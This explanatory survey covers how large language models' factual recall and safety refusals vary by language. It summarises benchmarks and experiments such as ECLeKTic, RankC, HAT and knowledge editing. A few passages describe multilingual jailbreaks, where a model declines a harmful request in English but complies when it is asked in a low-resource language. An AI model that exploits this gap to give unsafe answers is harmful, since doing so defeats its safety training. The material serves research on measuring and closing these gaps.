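# Cross-lingual gaps in factual knowledge and refusal in large language models

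## What does it mean for a model's knowledge or refusals to depend on language?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question correctly in one language and get the same question wrong in another. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with film dubbing. Tobias Meister is the usual German voice of Brad Pitt. This is common knowledge on the German-language internet, and the German Wikipedia has an article on Meister, but none of the other eleven Wikipedias that Goldman and colleagues compared has one. A modern model should answer correctly when a user asks in German who dubs Pitt, but it may well name somebody else if the user asks in Hindi.

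Similarly, a model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in a language that has little text online.

German is the source language of the Meister fact, meaning the language in which the fact mostly appears in the training text. Any other language in which someone asks the same question is a target language, and the drop in accuracy from the source language to the target language is the cross-lingual knowledge gap. The gap concerns parametric knowledge, which consists of facts that a model can state from its trained weights alone. Researchers therefore measure it with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents or a search tool.

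### Where the unevenness comes from

A model picks up facts in pre-training, the first stage of its development. A training procedure runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Holding the name Meister in its weights helps the model continue sentences about Pitt's German voice, so after training on enough of them it probably will. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that recall of a fact rises with how often its subject appears in the training text, and that rare subjects stay difficult even for very large models. The same summary describes the sharing of facts between languages as limited, so a thousand German sentences about Meister may do little to help the model answer a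 question about him in Hindi.

The text available for training language models is not spread across languages in proportion to their speakers. Most developers draw on CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English accounts for 42.1% of CommonCrawl's pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers. Chinese accounts for 5.6% of the pages and 14.3% of the speakers, and Arabic for 0.7% of the pages and 4.1% of the speakers.

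A model's training data can be even more lopsided. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, note that about 90% of the training documents for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, were in English. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda estimated them by having downloadable models each generate 100,000 passages without a prompt, then counting the languages. English made up a far larger share of the output than it does of CommonCrawl. The method is indirect, but for Llama 2, where they could check it, the estimated ranking of languages matched the published one fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match).

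The text available in small languages also covers fewer topics. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text for training, includes 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model can learn a lot of grammar from a Bible translation, but nothing about local football or tax law.

After pre-training, developers give the model safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, mostly in English. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, trace weaker refusals in other languages to a mismatch between the two stages: models learn to handle many languages in pre-training, but safety training did not cover those languages properly. A model can thus understand a harmful request in Bengali but have had little training in declining one in Bengali.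 The refusal gap is the resulting drop in the share of harmful requests that the model declines. If it declines 95 of 100 such requests in English and 80 of the same 100 in Swahili, the gap is 15 percentage points.

### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Researchers group languages by how much text is available for training. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of CommonCrawl, medium-resource if it makes up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. In their main test, the high-resource languages are Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, the medium-resource languages are Arabic, Korean and Thai, and the low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They took the approach from *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023), which splits the lowest group again at 0.01%.

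These labels describe how much text is available in a language and have little to do with its number of speakers. In Lai and colleagues' table, Bengali has 272 million speakers but makes up 0.093% of CommonCrawl, just below the cutoff for medium. Swedish has 13 million speakers and makes up 0.70%.

Other studies classify languages differently. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) sets the medium band at 0.01% to 1%, which would make Bengali a medium-resource language, though that study only tests European ones. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, puts Tamil, with 0.049% of the pages, in the middle of its three tiers, while the cut-offs used by Deng and colleagues would make it low-resource. It also places Khmer (0.009%) a tier above Kyrgyz (0.013%), so page share cannot be its only criterion. The shares themselves are uncertain, because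 *M-GATE* warns that the software which identifies a page's language probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, including Khmer. Findings about "low-resource languages" may therefore concern quite different languages in different studies, so it is useful to check which ones the researchers tested.

### Three reasons for a missing answer

Suppose a model fails to name Meister when asked in Hindi. It may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but fail to retrieve it in Hindi. It may also retrieve the name but decline to give it, perhaps because safety training has made it more likely to refuse questions about individuals.

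Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test to separate facts that a model never learned from facts that it learned but cannot recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it finish the sentence in one task and answer a question about the fact in another. They sampled eight responses per task and counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct. They counted a fact as known only if the model met the same threshold, without the passage, on each of four questions. Two questions went in one direction, such as where a band played its first gig, and two in the reverse, such as which band played its first gig at that club.

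Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% of them when answering straight away. Someone using an ordinary accuracy score would have treated all these failures as missing knowledge. The storage figure may be slightly too high because a passage can make an answer easier to guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to screen out guessable facts.

They did not vary the language, so their results don't show how much of a cross-lingual gap is a failure of recall. But the distinction between lacking a fact and failing to express it still applies across languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), a study of how models judge the same claims in eight languages, recommends first checking which of the two has happened before concluding that a model lacks a fact in some language.

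A model with a weak command of a language may get a question wrong because it does not understand it. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing questions about a particular region with questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as those in physics or mathematics. If a model goes wrong outside English about as often on physics as on regional facts, general difficulty with the language is the more likely cause. In the dubbing case, one can instead paste the German article into the prompt and ask the question in Hindi. When Goldman and colleagues did this across their questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash got nearly all of them right, so that model seldom failed because it could not read the question.

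Refusals rarely distort the results of ordinary knowledge tests, but they do occur, at rates that vary by language and model. In *HealMed* (2026), four models answered open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 responses per language. GPT-4o declined none in English and 2% in Zulu, while the newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall. When a model refuses, the tester cannot tell whether it knew the answer.

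### Four measures on one small table

In a hypothetical case, a tester asks a model four questions about Germany, first in German (the source language) and then in English (the target language).

| Question | Answer in German | Answer in English |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where was this television presenter born? | right | right |
| 2. Who dubs this film star? | right | wrong |
| 3. What is the maximum dose of this cough syrup? | right | declines to answer |
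| 4. Who founded this small-town brewery? | wrong name | same wrong name |

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. The model's accuracy is 75% in German and 25% in English, a gap of 50 points. In published tests, a second language model, called the model judge, often marks the answers.

The three English misses seem to have different causes. The model evidently knows the dubbing actor's name, since it gives it in German. It also knows the dose but declines to state it. It probably never learned the brewery's right name, although the results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it in either language. A tester who sees only "25%" cannot tell these cases apart. Romanou and colleagues similarly sort real answers into those that are right in both languages, only in English, only in the original language, or in neither. In their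 data, the leading commercial models mostly do better in the original language than in English.

Cross-lingual consistency is the share of questions that the model answers the same way in both languages, whether right or wrong. Questions 1 and 4 qualify, so consistency is 50%. One of those two shared answers is wrong, so a consistency figure needs an accuracy figure alongside it.

The transfer rate asks what becomes of the facts that the model does get right in the source language:

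transfer rate = (questions right in both languages) ÷ (questions right in the source language)

Here that is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. Goldman and colleagues also report overall success, which divides by all the questions and would be 25% here. They report both because a weak model can have a high transfer rate. A model that correctly answered only the question about the presenter's birthplace, but did so in both languages, would have a transfer rate of 100%. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "knowledge transfer" to mean accuracy in the target language, whether or not the model answers correctly in the source language.

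An any-language score counts a question as a success if the model succeeds in at least one language. Questions 1 to 3 pass, so the score is 75%. This equals the German accuracy, because English adds no further successes, and is three times the English accuracy. Diskind and colleagues caution that such a score can be too optimistic, since every extra attempt is another chance to be right by luck. A model that guesses blindly among four options is right 25% of the time, but if it guesses afresh in ten languages, it is right at least once on about 94% of questions.

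Deng and colleagues apply the same rule to harmful requests, counting a request as successful if it gets an unsafe answer in any one of the languages. Their basic measure is the share of unsafe answers, with a separate category for irrelevant or garbled replies. In languages that the model handles badly, refusals can therefore fall without an equal rise in unsafe answers.

### Elicitation and the lower bound

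Elicitation is any attempt to get a model to show ability that its default answers do not show. It can be as simple as giving a hint. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language a fact came from, its overall success rate rose from 34.5% to 41.4%. Adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it further, but that is a less clean test because the title is sometimes the answer, as in the question about Pitt's German voice.

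Another method is to let the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which developers call thinking. Among models built for this, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. Some of these recoveries may be inference or lucky guesses, since thinking also produced correct answers for 5–20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. Diskind and colleagues had models work through a question in a different language from the user's, and the models again recovered facts that they had missed when asked directly.

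None of these methods changes the weights or gives the model a document to consult. Guessing aside, a default score is therefore a lower bound on what a model knows, because a model that answers one prompt in one language incorrectly may still produce the fact with a different prompt or language. Elicitation raises this bound but cannot make it exact, since an untried prompt or language may bring out more.

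## How often does a model know a fact in one language and miss it in another?

When a fact appears online mainly in one language, even strong models often fail to state it in others. In tests published up to June 2026, the best models got between a fifth and a third of the facts they had right in the source language wrong in the average target language. Many smaller models missed about half. These figures come from ECLeKTic, the benchmark by Goldman and colleagues that includes the question about Brad Pitt's German voice. Earlier tests had found that accuracy differs between languages, but they could not measure whether a model shares facts between them.

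### The first multilingual tests

Early tests gave the model a sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of People's Republic of China is _", and counted it as knowing the fact if it filled in the right name. *X-FACTR* (2020) did this in 23 languages and *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) in 53. Both found large differences between languages. In *Multilingual LAMA*, for example, mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google, did clearly better in English than in Japanese or Thai. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) report in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* that the two studies mostly found accuracy below 10% outside English and a few other European languages.

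A model can be equally accurate in two languages but get different questions right in each. *X-FACTR* therefore also measured overlap, the share of questions mBERT got right in both languages out of those it got right in at least one. The highest overlap was only 34%, for English and Dutch. But overlap also falls when a model is weaker in one language than the other. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in English and 15 in Hungarian, the overlap cannot exceed 25%, even if it gets all 15 right in English too.

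### RankC: consistency without accuracy

Qi and colleagues designed RankC to measure consistency between languages independently of accuracy. They assembled the same 6,792 questions in 17 languages, each with about ten candidate answers. In each language, the model ranks the candidates by the probability it assigns them, and RankC compares the rankings from two languages.

Their own worked example asks for the original language of *The Godfather*, with three candidates. Asked in English, the model ranks them Italian, English, Russian. Asked in Spanish, it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The calculation has four steps:

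1. Compare the top candidate in each list. Both are Italian, so the overlap is 1.
2. Compare the top two. Only Italian is in both lists, so the overlap is 1/2.
3. Compare the top three. All three match, so the overlap is 1.
4. Take a weighted average that favours the top of the list. With N candidates, the weight of step j is proportional to e^(N−j), which here gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The score is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 1/2 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88. RankC for English and Spanish is the average of these scores over all questions. Here the model's top-ranked answer is wrong in both languages, since the film's original language is English. The score is still high because the two rankings largely agree.

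With ten candidates, the comparison of first choices accounts for 63% of the weight in RankC. Two languages that always share a first choice therefore score at least 63%, which Qi and colleagues treat as high consistency. Two unrelated rankings would average about 16%, because two random sets of j candidates out of ten share, on average, a fraction j/10 of their members. The three main models that Qi and colleagues tested averaged between 25% and 32% across language pairs, closer to the 16% expected by chance than to 63%. Across a roughly fivefold increase in the size of the BLOOM models, accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, but RankC rose by only about two points.

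A small experiment suggests that RankC reflects how facts are connected across languages inside a model. Qi and colleagues altered the weights of one BLOOM model so that its English output named Microsoft as Steve Jobs's employer. The false fact carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, which had high RankC scores with English. In Hungarian and Greek, which had low scores, the model still ranked Apple above Microsoft. Five other edits followed the same pattern.

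RankC is still used, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). But it needs the model's probability for every candidate answer, which the leading commercial models do not provide (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, 2025). It also cannot show where an answer came from. If the training data stated in all 17 languages that Beijing is the capital of China, a model could be perfectly consistent on that fact without having transferred it between languages.

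### How ECLeKTic isolates transfer

ECLeKTic tries to exclude facts that a model could have learned separately in each language. Goldman and colleagues took the July 2023 versions of Wikipedia in 12 languages and sampled 100 articles per language that had no counterpart in the other eleven. Each article also needed at least 200 characters of text and at least 100 views that year. Gemini, Google's language model, then wrote a question and answer based on each article's first ten sentences.

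Human annotators removed questions that gave away the answer, made no sense without the article, or asked about science or other general knowledge. They added context that a foreign reader would lack, such as specifying the Israeli version in a Hebrew question about the television show "Survivor". A second group of annotators corrected the machine translations into the other 11 languages, using English as an intermediate language. They dropped questions that would not make sense in translation, such as those about the meaning of a word.

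This left 384 questions, with the number per original language ranging from 16 for German to 64 for Hindi. Each question exists in all 12 languages, for a total of 4,608 versions. The questions are closed-book, and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers with access to the relevant passage.

The design assumes that Wikipedia coverage is a proxy for coverage in the training text. Goldman and colleagues argue that models are trained on a Wikipedia article several times, because developers tend to repeat such high-quality text. They also argue that an article with regular readers suggests wider interest in its topic in that language. They take a missing article as a sign that the fact is rare or absent online in that language.

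If a model never saw the source article, it will probably miss the question in the source language, and the transfer rate will then exclude the fact. A fact that also appears in the target language is more of a problem, because the model may have learned it there directly and will then seem to have transferred it. Published transfer rates could therefore be somewhat too high. For example, Piratla and colleagues found that Pavagadh, a place in one of the Hindi questions, also appears on English and Korean web pages. Models did transfer knowledge in that case too, since they got the question right in almost every language, including ones in which Piratla and colleagues found no mention of the place.

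Some evidence also suggests that obscure topics don't fully explain the low scores. Goldman and colleagues built a second set of 964 questions from heavily read articles that were missing in at least one of the 12 languages. The models ranked in the same order, and the best one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, had a transfer rate of 67.8%, compared with 65.0% on the main set. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* describes an experiment that controlled the training text directly and reports a transfer rate of 39.9% for facts that a model had learned in English and then had to state in Persian.

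### Knowing more and sharing more

Together, overall success and the transfer rate, which Goldman and colleagues call the transfer score, also reveal a model's accuracy in the source language:

overall success = (right in both ÷ all questions)
= (right in source ÷ all questions) × (right in both ÷ right in source)
= source-language accuracy × transfer rate

Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success of 41.6% and a transfer rate of 65.0%. Dividing the first by the second gives a source-language accuracy of about 64%. The last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation for the other models.

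| Model | Overall success | Transfer rate | Implied source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6% | 62.3% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1% | 38.9% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | 12% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

Gemini 2.0 Pro failed on 58% of the questions. It missed 36% in the source language itself, so those failures don't measure transfer. It answered the other 22% or so correctly in the source language but missed them in the target language. The weak models at the bottom of the table also had both problems. Overall success is source accuracy multiplied by transfer rate. Olmo's source accuracy was about a seventh of Gemini's and its transfer rate about a quarter, so its overall success was only one twenty-sixth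 of Gemini's.

### Scores since then

Piratla and colleagues ran ECLeKTic on newer models, including GPT-5 (50.9), Gemini 2.5 Pro (51.3) and DeepSeek-R1 (23.7). They call these figures "transfer scores" but define them as overall success, so the figures are not comparable with GPT-4o's transfer rate of 67.0. Dividing GPT-5's score by the source accuracy that Piratla and colleagues report gives a transfer rate of about 79%, which is higher than GPT-4o's.

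The most recent broad comparison, *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 models. The table below combines the two studies. Where a study does not report overall success or the transfer rate, the table gives a whole number calculated from the study's other figures.

| Model | Tested by | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Overall success | Transfer rate |
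|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Piratla and colleagues | 64.6% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Piratla and colleagues | 67.7% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Piratla and colleagues | 59.9% | 49.0% | 40.2% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Piratla and colleagues | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.7% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Bajpai and colleagues | 68.5% | 60.5% | 53% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Bajpai and colleagues | 52.8% | 44.1% | 37% | 70.0% |
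| Claude Opus 4.7 | Bajpai and colleagues | 55.5% | 45.2% | 37% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bajpai and colleagues | 50.9% | 44.5% | 34% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Bajpai and colleagues | 27.8% | 25.4% | 17% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Bajpai and colleagues | 28.1% | 22.6% | 16% | 55.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Bajpai and colleagues | 29.2% | 20.8% | 15% | 51.1% |

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its source accuracy differs by nine points between them. The studies used different judges and may have used different versions of ECLeKTic, since Piratla and colleagues describe about 5,500 examples and the original had 4,608. Small differences in accuracy between studies therefore mean little. The model's transfer rate was almost the same in both, at 67% and 66%.

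The transfer rate also depends on a model's settings. When Bajpai and colleagues turned off thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash, its rate fell from 66.0% to 44.9%, a larger difference than the one between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

Target accuracy is always higher than overall success in the table. For GPT-5 the difference is almost eight points, so in about 8% of cases it gave the right answer in the target language but not in the source language. This can happen even with facts that supposedly appear only in the source language, because models do not always give the same answer twice. A model that recalls a fact unreliably may miss it in German and then get it right in Hindi by chance.

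A model judge could create part of the gap by making more mistakes in some languages than in others. Piratla and colleagues found their judge slightly less reliable outside English. But about a fifth of ECLeKTic's questions have a year as the answer, which software can check without a judge. On this subset, Bajpai and colleagues measured 31.4% accuracy in the source language and 23.1% in target languages, so judging errors don't explain the whole gap.

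### Does a higher transfer rate mean better transfer?

The same uncertainty distorts the transfer rate. Suppose a model is unsure of every fact and has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the language. There is no gap between its languages, but it will get only half of the questions it answered correctly in German right in Hindi, so its transfer rate is 50%. A model that is more certain of its facts will have a higher transfer rate even if it is no better at sharing them between languages.

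Bajpai and colleagues correct for this by asking every question ten times in each language. They pair the model's accuracy on each question in the source language with its accuracy in the target languages, then fit a straight line through the origin to these pairs. The slope is their Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. A score of 100 means the model is as reliable in the target languages as in the source language, and the unsure model above would get 100.

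HAT shows less progress than the transfer rate does. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer rate rose from 66.0% to 78.0%, but HAT rose only from 81.7 to 84.6, which is within the margin of error. Gemini 3 Flash answers many more of these questions correctly in every language, but its knowledge seems to be only slightly better shared across languages than its predecessor's. Models also rank differently on HAT. The open model GPT-OSS-120B answers only half as many questions correctly in the source language as Claude Opus 4.7, but its HAT score is higher (82.2 against 73.5).

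Bajpai and colleagues conclude that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled, while multilingual tests of mathematics and academic reasoning are nearly solved. "Stalled" may be too strong. When they split the models by training data cutoff, the median HAT score on ECLeKTic was 65 for models with cutoffs before January 2025 and 75 for later ones. This is not a fair test of progress, however, because the older group contains only open models, several of them very small, while the newer group includes Gemini and Claude. Within the Gemma family, the score rose only from 63.8 for Gemma 3 27B to 68.6 for Gemma 4 31B, a difference within the margin of error.

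### Script and size

Facts transfer much better between languages that share a script. In Goldman and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.0 Pro, the transfer rate ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian. These extremes are based on very few questions, since only 16 come from German, but the pattern appears across many language pairs. Indonesian is unrelated to German, French and Spanish but also uses the Latin alphabet, and facts transferred between it and those languages about as well as they did among the three. Japanese facts also transferred better to Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, than to most other languages.

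Bajpai and colleagues found the same effect across the 20 models they tested. The average HAT score on ECLeKTic was 79.1 when the source and target languages shared a script and 61.7 when they did not. In mathematics the two scores were nearly equal, at 89.6 and 89.1. A different script therefore seems to interfere with recalling particular people, places and organisations much more than with reasoning.

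Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, but facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time. A model that makes good use of Hindi text can evidently still answer Hindi speakers poorly on facts from sources in other languages.

Larger models know more facts, but they do not share a much larger portion of them across languages. Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to more than 70 billion weights. Overall success rose with almost every increase in size. The transfer rate rose quickly up to 14 billion weights, but a fivefold increase beyond that added only about seven points. The Gemma 3 models show a similar pattern. Accuracy in the target languages rose from 15.2% with 12 billion weights to 19.8% with 27 billion,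 while HAT stayed at 64.

### Facts about 13 countries

In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) matched each of 13 languages with one country, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia and Swahili with Kenya. They then asked models which country a city, artist, athlete, landmark, festival or politician belongs to. The benchmark has about 10,000 items, made up of about 800 questions each asked in 13 languages. In their leading example, several models correctly answered in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, but failed when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili.

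They tested 14 open models and compared two error rates. The home error, h, is the error rate on facts about a country in that country's own language. The away error, a, is the error rate on facts about a country in any of the other languages. From these they calculate three scores, each running from 0 to 1:

- Factual Recall Score = 3/2 × (1/(h + a + 1) − 1/3), which is high when both errors are low.
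- Knowledge Transferability Score = 2 × (1/(|h − a| + 1) − 1/2), which is high when the two errors are similar.
- X-FaKT, the harmonic mean of the other two.

The combined score, X-FaKT, is necessary because a model that is equally bad in every language gets a perfect score for transferability. All 14 models had a lower home error than away error. Llama-3-70B did best, with a home error of 2.4%, an away error of 9.9% and an X-FaKT of 0.85. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B had errors of 34.7% and 66.0%, and an X-FaKT of 0.34.

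The home advantage was about as large in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones. In high-resource languages, the average error was 3.8% on home facts and 29.8% on facts about other countries. In low-resource languages, the figures were 29.5% and 53.9%. So a model asked in English or French about another country was wrong about as often as a model asked in Nepali or Swahili about Nepal or Kenya.

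Some of this advantage may come from guessing. The right answer to every home question in Arabic is "Saudi Arabia", so a model that always gave this answer in Arabic would have a home error of zero there. Models do make similar guesses. In another of Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, a text stated that Li Wei lived in Russia, and Mistral-7B denied it on the grounds that the name was Chinese. The Al Shashai example could also reflect a guess from the language and the name. ECLeKTic is less prone to this problem because its questions ask for many different names, dates and places.

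According to Qi and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, GeoMLAMA (2022), found that the best language for asking a model about everyday knowledge of a country was often not the country's own. GeoMLAMA tested older models and a different kind of knowledge, so it does not directly contradict Aggarwal and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that the local language always works best.

### Mixed languages and locally written questions

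Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) took MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice exam questions, and translated the answer options into randomly chosen languages. A question about the capital of France might offer "Paris" and "Berlin" in English, "Rome" in Korean and "Madrid" in Japanese. According to Piratla and colleagues, who reused the test, Chua and colleagues attributed the resulting errors to barriers between what a model knows in different languages. Piratla and colleagues disagree because, when they took the majority of ten answers per question, the models chose the same option in the original and mixed versions roughly 95% of the time. This suggests that the errors come more from answers varying between attempts than from missing knowledge.

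The mixed format prevents a model from answering purely by associating words within one language. But almost nobody writes questions like this, so some errors may come from the confusing format. The model also only has to recognise the right answer, and most of the facts are general knowledge it could have learned in many languages. The test therefore gives little indication of how often a Hindi speaker will miss out on a fact the model knows in German.

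The questions in MultiLoKo (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) are closer to what people might really ask. There are 500 for each of 31 languages, written about locally relevant topics rather than translated from a common English set. Human translators then translated the questions from the 30 other languages into English, and the English questions into those 30 languages. The benchmark can therefore measure both how much a model knows about topics that matter to a language's speakers and whether it does better in that language or in English.

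Piratla and colleagues used MultiLoKo's English questions and their translations. GPT-5 had an overall success of 65.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.1% and DeepSeek-R1 29.8%. All three did better than on ECLeKTic, GPT-5 by 14 points. This does not show that facts transfer more easily out of English, because overall success includes accuracy in the source language, and the models may know more of the English facts to begin with. MultiLoKo also does not check whether a fact is missing from other languages. Many topics that interest Americans are also covered on Japanese web pages, so a right answer in Japanese may only mean that the model learned the fact in Japanese.

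## Why does a fact known in one language fail to appear in another?

A model that names Tobias Meister in German but not in Hindi could be failing at several points. It may store facts separately by language, so that what it learned from German text is missing when the question is in Hindi. It may find the name but go wrong in the last steps, when it produces the answer in Hindi. Or it may favour the right answer in Hindi too, but so weakly that it often gives another.

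The best evidence for separate storage comes from small models. In leading models and widely used languages, weak recall of the right answer seems to explain more of the gap than separate storage does. The estimate that weak recall fits 90 to 95% of questions is probably too high, though.

Some misses have simpler causes. Romanou and colleagues found regional questions, concentrated in certain countries, that models missed both in English and in the region's own language. The models may never have learned the answers. Weak reading comprehension also plays a part. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the text they needed to answer each question, and their scores still depended on the language of the text, with an average gap of 0.078. The gap tended to be larger in languages with fewer resources. Weak comprehension can't explain much of the ECLeKTic results,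 though, since Gemini 2.0 Flash answered nearly all of those questions when given the source article.

### Does a model store a separate copy for each language?

Knowledge editing is one way to test whether two languages draw on the same stored fact. Qi and colleagues, for example, edited a model in English to change Steve Jobs's employer from Apple to Microsoft. If such an edit also changes the answer in another language, the two languages probably rely on the same weights. If it doesn't, the other language may have its own copy of the fact.

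Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, ran this test on models with about 7 billion weights, using facts in 13 languages and seven scripts. They edited 500 known facts per language and counted how often the false answer spread to each of the other languages. For comparison, they measured how often a fact known in one language was also known in another.

Models often had the right answer in two languages without sharing it between them. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, 36% of the facts known in one language were also known in a language with a different script, but only 8.4% of edits to a fact in one language carried over to the other. Edits carried over much more often between languages with the same script, at 37.6% in Mistral, a mainly English model. They also carried over more often among Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian than between these languages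 and those in the Latin alphabet, even though the three languages' correct answers overlapped more with those of the Latin-alphabet languages.

Extra training on two languages did little to help edited facts transfer between them. A version of Mistral with further training on Hebrew and English could be edited reliably in either language, but only 10% of Hebrew edits carried over to English and 6% of English edits to Hebrew. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier found that edited facts also transferred poorly from English to Chinese.

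There were exceptions. In BLOOM, for example, 28% of Italian edits carried over to Hindi. An edit that fails to carry over is also weaker evidence than one that succeeds. Ifergan and colleagues used methods that mostly alter the model's middle layers, and they acknowledge that there may be several ways to change an answer in one language. An edit could redirect the English question to Microsoft while leaving a shared record of Apple intact for Hungarian.

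#### Removing facts from the training text

Controlling the training text avoids this problem. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* took a small English model of 572 million weights and continued its training on several versions of a Persian text, which differed in how much information about the subjects of 500 facts had been removed. It then had each resulting model choose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones.

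| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| All of it | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those that name the subject | 28.0% |
| Without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% |

Training on the full Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the model that had seen no Persian. When every mention of the subjects was removed from that text, the gain was only 6.4 points. Removing random text instead made no real difference, so the model had evidently learned most of these facts from Persian rather than carried them over from English.

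Some knowledge did transfer from English to Persian. The model without the subjects had a transfer rate of 39.9%, but it was right in Persian on only 24.4% of the facts it didn't know in English. The number of English mentions of a subject also mattered. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions scored barely above the 26% floor, while those with 1 to 10 million reached 51%. With the full Persian text, that last group reached 82%.

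This helps explain why a model can know little in English about things that matter to Persian speakers. The typical Persian-related subject had 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for the typical subject of general interest, so there was often no knowledge to transfer from English.

#### Invented facts and two copies of English

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained bilingual models from scratch and mixed in 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. No model could have met these facts elsewhere. Each fact appeared in between 0 and about 1,000 documents in each language, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

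accuracy in Arabic = a + b × (Arabic documents) + c × (English documents)

Here b is the benefit of one more Arabic document and c is the benefit of one more English document. The score is c ÷ b as a percentage, averaged over both directions. It measures how much reading a fact in the other language helps relative to reading it in the same language, so it would be 100% if a document's language made no difference.

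For English and Arabic, a model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9%, and one with 7 billion scored 5.9%. A small English–Russian model scored 1.9%. Mixing Arabic and English words in the same sentences, or training the model to represent matching passages similarly, raised the small English–Arabic model's score to at most 2.5%.

Gaber and colleagues then trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the identity of each token. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads, and it learns a list of numbers to represent each one. The score was −2.6%, effectively zero, so the model had learned English twice without connecting the copies. A larger model did no better, and neither did one that read the same documents in both copies.

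When the researchers forced matching tokens to share 20% of their representation, the score was 8.6%. At 50%, it was 82.7%. Replacing each Arabic word with its English counterpart, while keeping Arabic word order and grammar, raised the English–Arabic score from 0.9% to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary, the score was only 3.0%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters didn't help.

This may explain why facts transfer better between languages that share a script. "Brad Pitt" looks the same in German and Indonesian, so a model can use the same tokens for his name in both, while Hindi spells it in Devanagari. But even when English words replaced the Arabic ones, the model used the other language only about an eighth as much as the language of the question, so differences in vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

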